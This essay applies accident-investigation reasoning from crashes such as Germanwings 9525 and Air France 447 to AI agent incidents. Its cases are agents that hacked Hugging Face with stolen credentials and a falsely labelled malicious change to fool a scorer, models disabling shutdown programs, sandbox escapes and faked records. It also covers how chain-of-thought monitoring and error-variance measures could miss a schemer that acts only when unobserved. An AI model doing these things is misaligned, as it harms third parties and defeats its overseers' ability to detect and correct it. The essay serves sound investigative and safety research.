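The last question is the most useful, because the two explanations predict different behaviour. A model that would attack only a practice target should stop, or at least check, once it identifies the target as real. If it carries on after that, the mistake no longer explains its actions, even if its commands don't change. Missing a single sign that the target is real proves less, since a well-made practice target may also contain convincing company names and records. The three breaches may also have different causes, so evidence of a mistake in one would not explain the others.

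The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has also described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. A mistake about the setting explains an escape less well, because an agent usually has to notice a boundary to find a way around it. These agents could still have thought that getting out was part of the challenge.

### Chain of thought as evidence of purpose

Without the agents' chains of thought, the Hugging Face intrusion would be hard to tell from ordinary crime. The agents used stolen credentials, copied private data and gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. An intruder who wanted data to sell might do the same, so the actions alone give little evidence about whether the motive was profit (a likelihood ratio near 1). The chains of thought discuss flags and scorers at length, which makes theft for profit very unlikely.

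The agents' reasoning also showed aims that their tasks alone would not predict. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results. One still had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It first objected that this would forfeit its chance of passing, then decided that its chance was already close to zero. An investigator who saw only its actions might have attributed the early finish to a fault or a mistake.

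There is some reason to trust what the agents wrote, because they openly discussed deceiving the scorer and the investigators found no evidence that they tailored their reasoning to fool it. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would see their actions but not their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models may have had little incentive to disguise them. Statements that pilots or AI agents do not expect an examiner to read are usually better evidence than explanations they give afterwards.

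Even so, a chain of thought can be ambiguous enough to mislead an investigator. One agent considered keeping a method off the board to avoid a "service patch". The agent may have meant a routine software fix, or it may have worried that people would notice the attack and respond. Only the second meaning would suggest that it was hiding from humans. Outside readers also have limited material to judge from, because OpenAI allowed the joint report to quote only 30 passages of reasoning word for word. The investigators paraphrased the others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning.

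An agent's actions can also suggest a purpose that its chain of thought leaves out. The investigators found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and then only weakly. But one agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". People may read such descriptions, so the false label is some evidence that the agent was trying to deceive them, whatever it wrote in its reasoning.

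The reason an agent gives for an action may not be what caused it. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, the model increasingly probed out-of-bounds systems and was sometimes rewarded for it. An agent with that habit might have attacked Hugging Face whatever its peers did, and its stated reason, "peers doing it", might be little more than a justification.

The re-run test could help separate causes from justifications, but the investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI did try ExploitGym with the system prompt and software from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments with this setup, the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The Codex prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds. It may have clarified a limit the agents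 had not understood, or made them give more weight to one they already knew. The Hugging Face transcripts favour the second explanation, since agents there often described the limit correctly before crossing it.

Future investigators may learn less from a model's reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased monitorability, meaning that it is harder to detect what the model is doing and why by reading its chain of thought. When monitorability decreases, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

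If a reader can spot 95 of every 100 agents with a hidden aim and never suspects an honest one (these numbers are invented), then finding nothing suspicious is strong evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for a hidden aim over honesty. If the reader can spot only 70, the ratio rises to 0.3, and the same finding is much less reassuring. An explicit admission would lose less of its value, because an agent that writes that a target is out of bounds and then attacks it still gives strong evidence that it knew, even if many other agents would have written nothing.

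## Persistence and preparation compared in cockpits and AI logs

Persistence and preparation do not prove intent, because confused pilots persisted as stubbornly as deliberate ones and most preparatory acts also have an ordinary use. The table compares the six flights with the AI cases. For the AI cases, the last column gives the researchers' or company's conclusion, because no accident authority investigated them.

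| Case | Warning given | Warning understood | Preparatory acts | Others present | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Stall warning, 54 seconds without a break | Probably not | None found | Second co-pilot, later the captain | Crew failed to diagnose the stall |
| LAM 470 | Knocking; ground proximity alerts | Probably | Target altitude set below ground before the descent | Nobody | Clear intent, motive unknown |
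| Germanwings 9525 | Radio calls, buzzer, knocking; ground proximity warning | Probably at first, later unproven | 100-foot selections on the previous flight | Nobody | Deliberate and planned |
| Atlas Air 3591 | Caution beeper; captain pulling the other way | Probably not until the aircraft left cloud | None found | Captain and jump-seat pilot | Disorientation after an accidental mode change |
| China Eastern 5735 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Not established | No final report |
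| Air India 171 | One pilot's question about the fuel | Unknown | None known | Both pilots | No final report |
| Shutdown tests | Shutdown notice, sometimes with an order to comply | Often taken for part of a puzzle | Disabling the shutdown program | Nobody | Mostly conflicting instructions |
| Hugging Face attack | Limits in the task instructions | Yes, by at least some agents | Sharing stolen credentials; faking records | About 1,200 agents | Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked |
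| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Misconfigured evaluations |

### Counting the seconds

On the two deliberate flights, LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525, the first ground proximity warning came 25 seconds before the recording ended. The confused pilot of Air France 447 kept the nose up through 54 seconds of continuous stall warning. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) counts more than 70 soundings during the descent, presumably including each repeat within a longer warning. On Atlas Air 3591, the other confused flight, the elevators began to move nose-up 16 seconds after the caution beeper. No cut-off in seconds could separate the two groups, because the confused flights have both the longest and the shortest times.

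The measured length of persistence also depends on which warning the investigator counts from. The Germanwings co-pilot persisted for 7 minutes 19 seconds after the first unanswered radio call. An investigator who already suspects a pilot can usually find an earlier warning to count from, which makes the persistence look longer.

How long an input persists is even weaker evidence of intent in an AI log than in flight data. An agent may retry a failing command forty times in a minute with small changes, often just to find the mistake in it.

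### Perceived, credible, tracked

It is more useful to ask whether the pilot noticed the warning, whether he found it credible, and whether his response changed when the warning started, stopped or became more urgent. A response can change in these ways and still be wrong.

A recording of an alarm shows that it sounded, but not whether the crew understood it. The crew of Air France 447 barely mentioned the stall warning while discussing their other problems, which supports the BEA's view that they never understood they were stalling.

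A pilot who notices a warning may still not believe it, and the Air France crew may have taken theirs for a false alarm. Knocking on the cockpit door is harder to dismiss but less informative, since the pilot learns that someone wants to come in but not that the plane is about to hit the ground.

The pilots' response to new evidence separates the cases best. Both the Air France and Atlas Air pilots changed what they were doing when the evidence in front of them changed. The Air France pilot set full thrust as the continuous stall warning began, and later raised the nose at least twice when the warning restarted. He was probably reacting to the warning, but with the wrong remedy. On Atlas Air 3591, the nose-down inputs changed to a hard pull when the aircraft came out of cloud. AVweb's *Captain, First Officer Divided Control In Fatal Atlas Air 767 Crash* puts the pull at more than 4 g.

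The pilots of LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 did not change their target altitudes after the ground proximity warnings. That alone is not conclusive, since 25 seconds is little time to respond and the Germanwings co-pilot may have lost consciousness by then. His earlier speed settings are better evidence. He raised the target speed twice after the controller had started calling, the second time after the door buzzer had also sounded. He may not have been reacting to the calls, but he was awake and made the descent steeper each time, despite having several reasons to reconsider.

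A quick correction is not always evidence that the original input was a mistake. On Air India 171, both fuel switches were back at "run" within 10 to 14 seconds of the cutoff (Hindustan Times, *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?*, 2026). The correction was a response to the loss of power, but if one person cut off the fuel and another restored it, it is evidence only of what the second person wanted.

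### The same test in a log

An investigator can apply the same test to an AI agent's action log. The first part, whether the agent could have perceived a refusal, is easier to settle than in a cockpit because the investigator can check whether the refusal was in the agent's context, the text the model can process when it chooses its next action. The full log is not enough, because the software that runs the agent may shorten or drop older text during a long task. If the agent's later reasoning mentions the refusal, the agent registered it, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence either way.

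Suppose an agent has to free space on a server, and its command to delete a folder returns the error "permission denied: backups, do not delete". The agent's next action shows whether it respected the refusal or worked around it.

- If it repeats the command with quotation marks around the folder's name, it has probably taken the refusal for a typing error.
- If it looks for another folder to delete, it has complied.
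- If it gives itself administrator rights and then deletes the backups, it has worked around the refusal, which it could hardly do without registering it.

A person can ignore a warning without noticing it, but has to notice it to work around it. Nobody has shown that a pilot on any of these flights silenced an alarm, but many models in Palisade's tests disabled the shutdown program, so they had clearly registered the notice. That doesn't show they took it as genuine. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge, in which case disabling the program would be solving a puzzle rather than defying anyone.

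It is harder for an AI agent than for a pilot to judge whether a warning is credible, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent can issue a false one. In the *ShutdownMod* experiments, Fable 5 persisted less when the stop request was more credible, as one would hope, but an investigator who saw only its responses to unsigned requests could easily have called its persistence resistance.

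An investigator can test whether a refusal influenced an agent by deleting it from the log, restarting the agent from that point many times, and counting how often it takes the same action. If the rate is the same as in runs with the refusal left in, the refusal had no influence. This does not show whether the agent missed the refusal or disregarded it, so the investigator still needs to examine the agent's reasoning.

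### Applying it to the Hugging Face agents

OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so nobody told the agents to stop. They persisted by crossing a limit that was in their instructions from the start, which is slightly different from carrying on after a correction and probably weaker evidence.

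The agents had certainly read the instructions, since they spent days trying to get round a warning that any approach except exploiting the specified flaw would fail. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* points out that the public code for ExploitGym does penalise an agent that first sees the answer by an unintended route. The agents may have found that code and assumed that OpenAI was using it. If so, they believed the warning and acted on it, though not in the way its writers intended.

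The evidence that the agents knew Hugging Face's servers were out of bounds comes from their reasoning, since the warning about scoring did not mention Hugging Face. The agent that refused to take part wrote "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it", according to a commenter quoting the report. It had inferred this from another agent's actions, without human help. This makes it harder to argue that the limit was too obscure for the others to recognise, although each agent had read different messages.

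The investigators used one AI agent to review the malicious change to Hugging Face's code and a second to check the first one's account. The second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the message board and may have thought it had the owner's approval too. Approval from the message board is a poor excuse, since other agents had no authority to grant access to a company's code. A belief that the owner had approved would matter a good deal if the attacker's reasoning supported it. But the attacker used stolen credentials and described the change falsely, and an agent that believed it had the owner's permission would have had no need to do either.

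### Ranking preparatory acts

A preparatory act is evidence of intent only to the extent that it is hard to explain innocently. The table ranks six acts from the easiest to the hardest to explain innocently. The order is a judgement, and the log equivalents are approximate.

| Act in the cockpit | Innocent explanation | Nearest act in an AI log |
|---|---|---|
| Door locks when it closes | Happens on every flight | Having the access that the developer gave it |
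| Hiding a medical or training record | Fear of losing a career | Leaving a failed attempt out of a summary |
| Switching off the autothrottle | Wanting to set thrust by hand | Switching off a test that keeps failing |
| Selecting LOCK when a colleague asks to come in | Fear of an intruder | Blocking an operator's access |
| Setting a target below ground while still in cruise | Huge error about the terrain | Building a tool that is useful only for a forbidden step |
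| Rehearsing a step only when alone | Idle play with a knob, or a fault | Trying a forbidden step only when no one is checking |

News reports often start with the weakest signs on this list. LAM 470's cockpit door would have been locked on an ordinary flight too, so IOL's report that the captain had locked his co-pilot out is weak evidence of intent. Selecting LOCK after a colleague's request to enter would be a much stronger sign, but no recording shows that the Germanwings co-pilot did this.

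Hiding an illness deserves less weight as evidence that a pilot meant to crash than it usually gets. The BEA thought the Germanwings co-pilot probably hid his because he feared losing his right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his employer's insurance would have given him a single payment of €58,799, and he had complained in a December 2014 email that his medical history made it difficult to buy more cover. A pilot in that position might well hide an illness so that he could keep flying for years. The first officer of Atlas Air 3591 also concealed facts that threatened his career, and nobody thinks he wanted to crash.

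Setting a target altitude below the ground ranks higher because it serves no purpose in normal flight. On LAM 470 it was a preparatory act in the strict sense, because it had no effect until someone changed the autopilot mode.

The altitude selections on the earlier Germanwings flight are the hardest to explain, because they served no purpose, the co-pilot made them when nobody could see, and he repeated them two hours later with fatal results. Rémi Jouty, the BEA's director, told The New York Times in May 2015 that "it is clear that this was some kind of rehearsal", citing the same actions in the same circumstances, with the co-pilot alone (Refinery29, 2015). The final report, ten months later, is less definite, and the co-pilot may instead have begun an attempt and abandoned it. The difference hardly matters to the question of intent, because he would have intended to crash when he began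 the attempt.

The co-pilot's change to the altitude setting went undetected mainly because the captain was out of the cockpit and the controllers could not see the setting. Refinery29 attributes this instead to how quickly he changed it back.

### Agents test things all day

One objection to applying this ranking to AI agents is that they routinely explore, and their developers want them to. An airline pilot has no reason to select an altitude of 100 feet while cruising just to see what happens. A coding agent working on an unfamiliar computer will list its own permissions, try commands on a copy, and switch off a faulty check to see whether the rest of a program works.

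As the objection says, most preparatory acts are weak evidence that an agent is harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the agents that go on to do harm first look up their permissions, and that one in five harmless agents does the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5, so the lookup should raise suspicion only slightly. Searching many logs makes the problem worse. An act that occurs in only 1 in 1,000 innocent runs will appear about 50 times in 50,000 such runs, so a search that large will find suspicious-looking acts even if every agent is harmless.

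Some acts keep their force:

- **Acts with no use for the task.** Switching off a failing test is ordinary when the agent is repairing the program that the test checks. Switching off the log of its own commands is not, unless the log is what it has to repair.
- **Acts that the agent misdescribes.** Exploration gives no reason to lie about it. The harmless label on the malicious change to Hugging Face's code is stronger evidence than the change alone.
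- **Acts that the agent drops when someone is checking.** Ordinary testing should occur at about the same rate either way.

The Hugging Face agents' behavior closely resembles the altitude selections. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found an agent faking part of its own record in a small test. Like a 100-foot setting that an agent or a pilot removes in time, such a test does no damage and shows that a later deception would work. It does not help find a security flaw, so exploration is a weak excuse. The agents wanted to fool a scorer, and their tests are evidence of that aim, but not of a wish to hide from people, which seldom came up in their reasoning.

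Preparation is harder to find in this incident than in a cockpit because the agent that found the credentials shared them with the others, so a preparatory act and the harmful acts it made possible can be in different logs. A commenter on the report worries that coordinated misbehaviour may not be obvious from any single transcript, and that an employee who handles alerts from hundreds of agents will see only summaries. That worry seems justified, since an investigator who read only one attacker's log could miss much of the preparation.

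The period under investigation also limits what investigators can find. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, while the web version of the outside investigators' report starts it on 26 June. According to another commenter, OpenAI also limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The BEA found the Germanwings rehearsal because the flight data recorder had kept the previous flight. If it had been allowed to read only the last ten minutes, it would have missed the best evidence of planning.

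### When the agent thinks nobody is looking

A pilot knows when his colleague has left the cockpit, but an AI model has to guess from the text whether anyone will check its work. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably in a test **evaluation awareness**. A model that took a forbidden step except when it suspected a test would most closely resemble a co-pilot who touches the altitude knob only when he is alone.

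The published rates do not show that pattern clearly. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, Gemini's reasoning mentioned a possible test or puzzle in 89% of the runs in which it had been told to comply and did not. If anything, this suggests that suspicion went with worse behaviour, but it cannot establish a link because it covers only disobedient runs. To measure the effect of suspicion, an analyst also needs the rate for the runs in which Gemini obeyed. If that rate were also 89%, suspicion would have made no difference.

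In *ShutdownMod*, the non-compliance rate was 1.4% in sessions with real developers, which looked least like tests, compared with 0.8% on coding tasks and 3.6% on command-line tasks. If models behaved well mainly because they had spotted a test, the sessions with real developers should have had the highest rate, but their rate fell between the other two. The kinds of work differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against such an effect. The funding-email experiment by Singh and colleagues also provides evidence against it.

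The original 59.3% for DeepSeek R1 under the threat of "unlearning" cannot be used as a rate of deliberate concealment. The low scores looked as if the model was hiding its ability, but the revisions that removed most of them changed more than one thing.

A cleaner test would run the same task in two versions that differ by one line, which says either that a person will read the log or that nobody will. Some differences would still be innocent, since an agent may reasonably write fuller explanations for a reader, much as pilots call out their actions when flying with another pilot but not when alone. A higher rate of the forbidden act in the unread version would be much harder to excuse. The sentence "nobody will read this" might also make a model suspect a test, which would spoil the comparison.

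### Working out the odds

When a pilot takes a preparatory step and then persists, multiplying the likelihood ratios makes the evidence of intent look overwhelming. Every figure in the following example is assumed. A pilot's commands have caused a crash, and before looking at the details an investigator puts the odds that he crashed deliberately at 1 to 20. The flight data show that he selected a much lower altitude before the descent began, without telling anyone. The voice recorder picked up knocking on the cockpit door, which he ignored.

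| Signature | If deliberate | If confused | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced low altitude | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| Ignored knocking | 60% | 2% | 30 |

If the two signatures are independent, the odds after both are

$$\frac{1}{20} \times 40 \times 30 = 60$$

or 60 to 1 in favour of a deliberate act, a probability of about 98%.

But the signatures are not independent, because neither is likely unless the pilot is alone. A colleague in the next seat would question the low altitude and could not be outside knocking. Suppose for simplicity that each signature occurs only when the pilot is alone, and that the two are independent when he is. The next table splits the same percentages into their parts. For example, a deliberate pilot is alone in 80% of cases and dials in the low altitude in half of those, which gives the 40% above.

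| Evidence | If deliberate | If confused | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot is alone | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Unannounced low altitude, given that he is alone | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Ignored knocking, given that he is alone | 75% | 40% | 1.875 |

The odds are now

$$\frac{1}{20} \times 16 \times 2.5 \times 1.875 = 3.75$$

or a probability of about 79%. The chance that the pilot was merely confused has gone from under 2% to 21%, although none of the evidence has changed. The first calculation was 16 times too high because it counted his being alone twice, once inside the 40 and again inside the 30.

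Most of the remaining strength comes from assuming that deliberate pilots are alone far more often than confused ones. That may be fair if a pilot who means to crash waits for his colleague to leave. But if the confused pilots in the cases compared had been alone just as often, the first ratio would be 1 instead of 16, and the odds would favour confusion by about 4 to 1.

Dependence weakens a signature much less if the signature is rare even among confused pilots who are alone. If the selected altitude were below the ground, and only 1 in 1,000 of those pilots would select it rather than 1 in 5, the odds would rise to 750 to 1 with the other figures unchanged. This is why the altitude settings provide so much of the evidence on LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525, while the locked doors and unanswered calls add fairly little.

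It is easy to make the same double-counting mistake with AI agents. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, but most ran the same model, shared one message board and held the same mistaken belief about the scorer, so their decisions amount to far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence. Running the model again without the board would show how much of the behaviour came from the board, but OpenAI has cut off access to the model.

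## Smooth and erratic behaviour compared in cockpits and AI logs

The autopilot flew the smooth descents of LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525, so they are poor evidence of how deliberate pilots behave. The pilot of Air France 447 was flying by hand in turbulence with degraded controls, which probably explains much of his stop-to-stop roll inputs.

A fair comparison would be between deliberate and confused pilots who all flew by hand or all used the autopilot. These three flights don't allow either comparison. Atlas Air 3591 adds a second confused pilot who flew by hand, but he mostly pushed the nose down, so confusion does not always produce erratic inputs. On China Eastern 5735, two people may have been moving the controls.

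The commands on the two deliberate flights were also less smooth than the flight paths. The Germanwings co-pilot kept adjusting the target speed, and on LAM 470 someone advanced the thrust levers and soon pulled them back. Investigators should therefore use the inputs, not the path, to judge how smoothly a pilot acted.

### Four measurements of a hand-flown input

| Measurement | What the analyst calculates | What else affects it |
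|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Largest movement from neutral, as a percentage of full travel | How strongly the aircraft responds to the control |
| Rate | Change in control position per second | How often the recorder samples the position |
| Reversals | Changes of direction per minute | Turbulence, and the smallest movement the analyst counts |
| Following | Correlation between the input and the aircraft's motion just before it | The aircraft's response to earlier inputs |

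Suppose a recorder samples the sideways position of two sidesticks once a second, as a percentage of full travel, with right as positive. The first stick's readings are 0, 20, 40, 60, 60, 60, and the second's are 0, 60, −40, 50, −60, 20. Both sticks reach a maximum deflection of 60%. But the largest change between samples is 20 points for the first stick and 110 for the second, and the second reverses direction four times while the first never does.

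The second trace looks like panic until the analyst compares it with the aircraft's motion. If the aircraft was rolling left before each movement to the right, and right before each movement to the left, the pilot was making corrections. The analyst can test for this with a delayed correlation,

$$r(d) = \mathrm{corr}\big(u(t+d),\ \varphi(t)\big)$$

where *u* is the stick position, *φ* is the bank angle (also positive to the right) and *d* is a short delay, such as half a second. A value near −1 means that the pilot was consistently moving the stick against the roll.

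Of the four, following is probably the most useful for judging what the pilot was trying to do. A pilot who opposes every roll wants the wings level, however jerky his inputs are. If his corrections are too late or too large, they roll the aircraft the other way and he has to correct again, so a steady aim can produce a very erratic trace. But the result applies only to roll, and a pilot could keep the wings level and still mean to fly into the ground.

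A flight recorder can miss reversals that happen between samples. If a stick moved left and right once a second and the recorder sampled it once a second, the data would show no reversals.

### Surprised pilots in a simulator

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested how surprise affects the way pilots handle a stall. The 20 airline pilots in the study averaged about 7,000 flying hours. After some practice, each pilot flew the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once expecting it and once not. The researchers varied the order so practice would not favour either condition.

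The simulator caused the stall by adding a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and by trimming the nose up without the pilot's knowledge. One wing stalled slightly before the other, so the aircraft also tended to roll. The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would come at a landmark. For the surprise stall, they led the pilots to believe the session had moved on to motion illusions, and asked them to climb at the landmark and notice how the pitch felt. This stall began about five seconds early, while the pilots were looking away from their displays to rate their motion sickness.

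| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by lowering the nose, with no large roll or rudder input at the same time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond promptly and fully to the stall warning, without setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

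The average time before a pilot's first significant input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though the distraction may account for some of the increase. All the pilots recovered in both conditions.

One pilot did everything on the list when he expected the stall. When the stall surprised him, he applied full nose-down and full roll control at the same time. He was opposing a roll that had developed during the stall, though his inputs might look erratic in the flight-recorder data.

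Large or badly ordered inputs are therefore a fairly normal result of surprise, even among experienced pilots who have just practised. This fits a warning in a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that startle and surprise can make pilots discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots failed to start cleanly with a nose-down input, but 4 also failed when they knew the stall was coming. That gives a modest likelihood ratio of 3.5 for surprise over expectation.

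The experiment does not show that smooth inputs are a sign of intent, because every pilot in it wanted to recover and the researchers scored the order and timing of the actions, not their smoothness. To test this directly, researchers could ask some pilots to fly a simulator into the ground by hand, confuse others into doing so, and give the traces to analysts who did not know which was which. A pilot following instructions in a simulator may still be much calmer than one who means to die.

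The experiment also had a baseline for each pilot, which accident investigators usually lack. Landman and colleagues recorded the controls 100 times a second. They marked the start of a nose-down response when the running sum of the pitch signal moved more than five standard deviations from its mean, measured over two minutes of level flight by the same pilot. In the simulator's still air, some pilots had not touched the roll control during those two minutes, so the researchers counted any roll input as a response. That rule would not work in turbulence. On Air France 447, the autopilot had been flying the cruise, so there was no calm manual flight at that altitude to compare with what followed.

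### Bias and variance in AI errors

An AI agent has no control column, but researchers can run the same task many times and see whether its errors repeat or scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts. **Bias** is the part that repeats, the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. **Variance** is the part that scatters, the spread of individual answers around that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

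$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over all the questions in a test. A score of 0 means the model never departs from its average behaviour, so any error is the same every time. A score of 1 means all the error is scatter.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server by deleting one of four folders, and only the old logs are safe to delete. Three agents each do the task ten times, with these invented results:

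| | Old logs (correct) | Backups | Invoices | Photos | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Agent C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The table uses a version of the split based on squared differences, one of several in the paper. The calculation for Agent A goes as follows:

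1. Write each choice as a 1 for the chosen folder and a 0 for each of the others, and write the correct answer in the same way.
2. A correct run has an error of 0. A wrong run has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Agent A is wrong in nine runs out of ten, so its average error is 1.8.
3. Its average choice is 0.1 for the old logs and 0.9 for the backups. The squared bias is therefore (1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.62.
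4. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and 0.18 divided by 1.8 is 0.1.

Agents A and B are wrong equally often, but the measure distinguishes them well. Agent A keeps deleting the backups, so its errors probably have a stable cause, while Agent B seems to choose almost at random. The measure works much less well for Agent C, which made the same mistake as Agent A but only once. Its score of 0.9 suggests a random slip, but an agent that deliberately destroyed backups in one run out of ten would get the same score.

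When only one error is possible, this version of error-incoherence equals the share of correct runs, so it depends on how rare the error is, whatever its cause. If every lapse in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments counts as the same error, Gemini scores 0.07 without an advance instruction and 0.84 with one, although the researchers attributed the lapses in both conditions to the same confusion over priorities.

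### Longer reasoning, more scatter

Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 samples for each question. Their tasks included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the software repairs, they compared which automated tests each run's code passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

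The most consistent finding was that errors scattered more when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more scattered, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

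Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Averaging helps with an exam question, but an agent cannot use it to undo an action it has already taken, such as deleting a folder.

The paper concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are likely to be inconsistent and to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an investigator who re-runs a long task after a harmful failure should often get a different outcome.

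### The dispute over "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that bias caused by lack of ability differs from bias caused by a tendency to misbehave, and that the results on model size are mixed at best.

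The objection to the name seems right, and the research team accepted much of it. In a comment on RobertM's post, a team member suggested the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency". The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the current paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it. He defended the paper, arguing that the link between longer tasks and scattered errors is extremely robust, and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered.

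The comparison with cockpits is loose because a pilot's jerky inputs vary within one flight, while error-incoherence measures variation between runs. An agent could repeatedly undo and redo its own work during a task and still delete the backups on every run. Its log would look erratic, but its error-incoherence would be zero.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about deceptive schemers, models that behave well under observation while pursuing a hidden aim. RobertM thinks the paper largely assumes them away. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want. That is true only in runs where it acts on its aim. If a schemer deletes the backups whenever it thinks nobody is checking, and this happens in one run out of ten, its results would match Agent C's and the measure would classify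 a consistent policy as scatter. Sorting the runs by whether the model thought someone was checking would reveal the bias, but the investigator would have to know to sort them that way.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long chain may justify several. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model answered it. This is a good reason not to treat scatter as a property of the model alone, though it does not refute the correlation.

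### A stable cause may not be a goal

If an AI agent makes the same error in nearly every run, the error probably has a stable cause. That cause could be an unwanted goal, but a misread instruction could produce the same record. For example, an agent might delete the backups because it has a goal of destroying them, or because it takes "clear the old copies" to mean the backups. The instruction is the same in every run, so the agent can misread it the same way each time.

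Consistent errors are common even when nobody would suspect a motive. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions that required combining information from several passages. In 61% of the cases that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong, it took at most two distinct sequences of actions across the ten runs, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Mehta attributes the consistent errors to an early wrong step that commits an agent to a wrong path. However, among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

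Lack of ability is another stable cause. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulation software, attributes some of the questions that agents always got wrong to the limits of the models' abilities. Such a failure would repeat however the instructions were worded.

A consistent goal can also produce varied behaviour. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, because a predictable player loses. The Hugging Face agents tried several ways of fooling the scorer, all to get a passing mark.

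Whether behaviour counts as consistent depends on what the investigator compares. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the details it gives each tool, and hypothesises that the order varies much less than the details. For judging intent, the result matters more than either. An agent might delete the backups with a typed command in one run, a script in the next and the storage provider's website in a third. The shared result suggests a common cause. Two other runs might use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the folder name, so that one deletes old logs and the other deletes backups.

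Once an investigator has found a stable cause, changing the task can help to identify it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes doing this in steps:

- **Repeat the relevant instruction just before the harmful action.** If the agent now behaves, it had lost track of the instruction during a long task.
- **Give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information.** If it asks and then avoids the harm, it had failed to check.
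- **Examine the failures that remain.** These would point to a fault in the model's values.

According to the post, few failures would remain after the first two steps, but nobody has reported running the test on the paper's data. The first step is also less decisive than it looks, because repeating an instruction makes it more prominent and so might also restrain an agent that had remembered it but given it too little weight.

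### One flight, many runs

An investigator cannot calculate a variance from the single trace a crash leaves. The log of Agent C's one bad run could look exactly like the log of any of Agent A's nine. The investigator would need more runs to find that Agent A often acts this way and Agent C rarely does.

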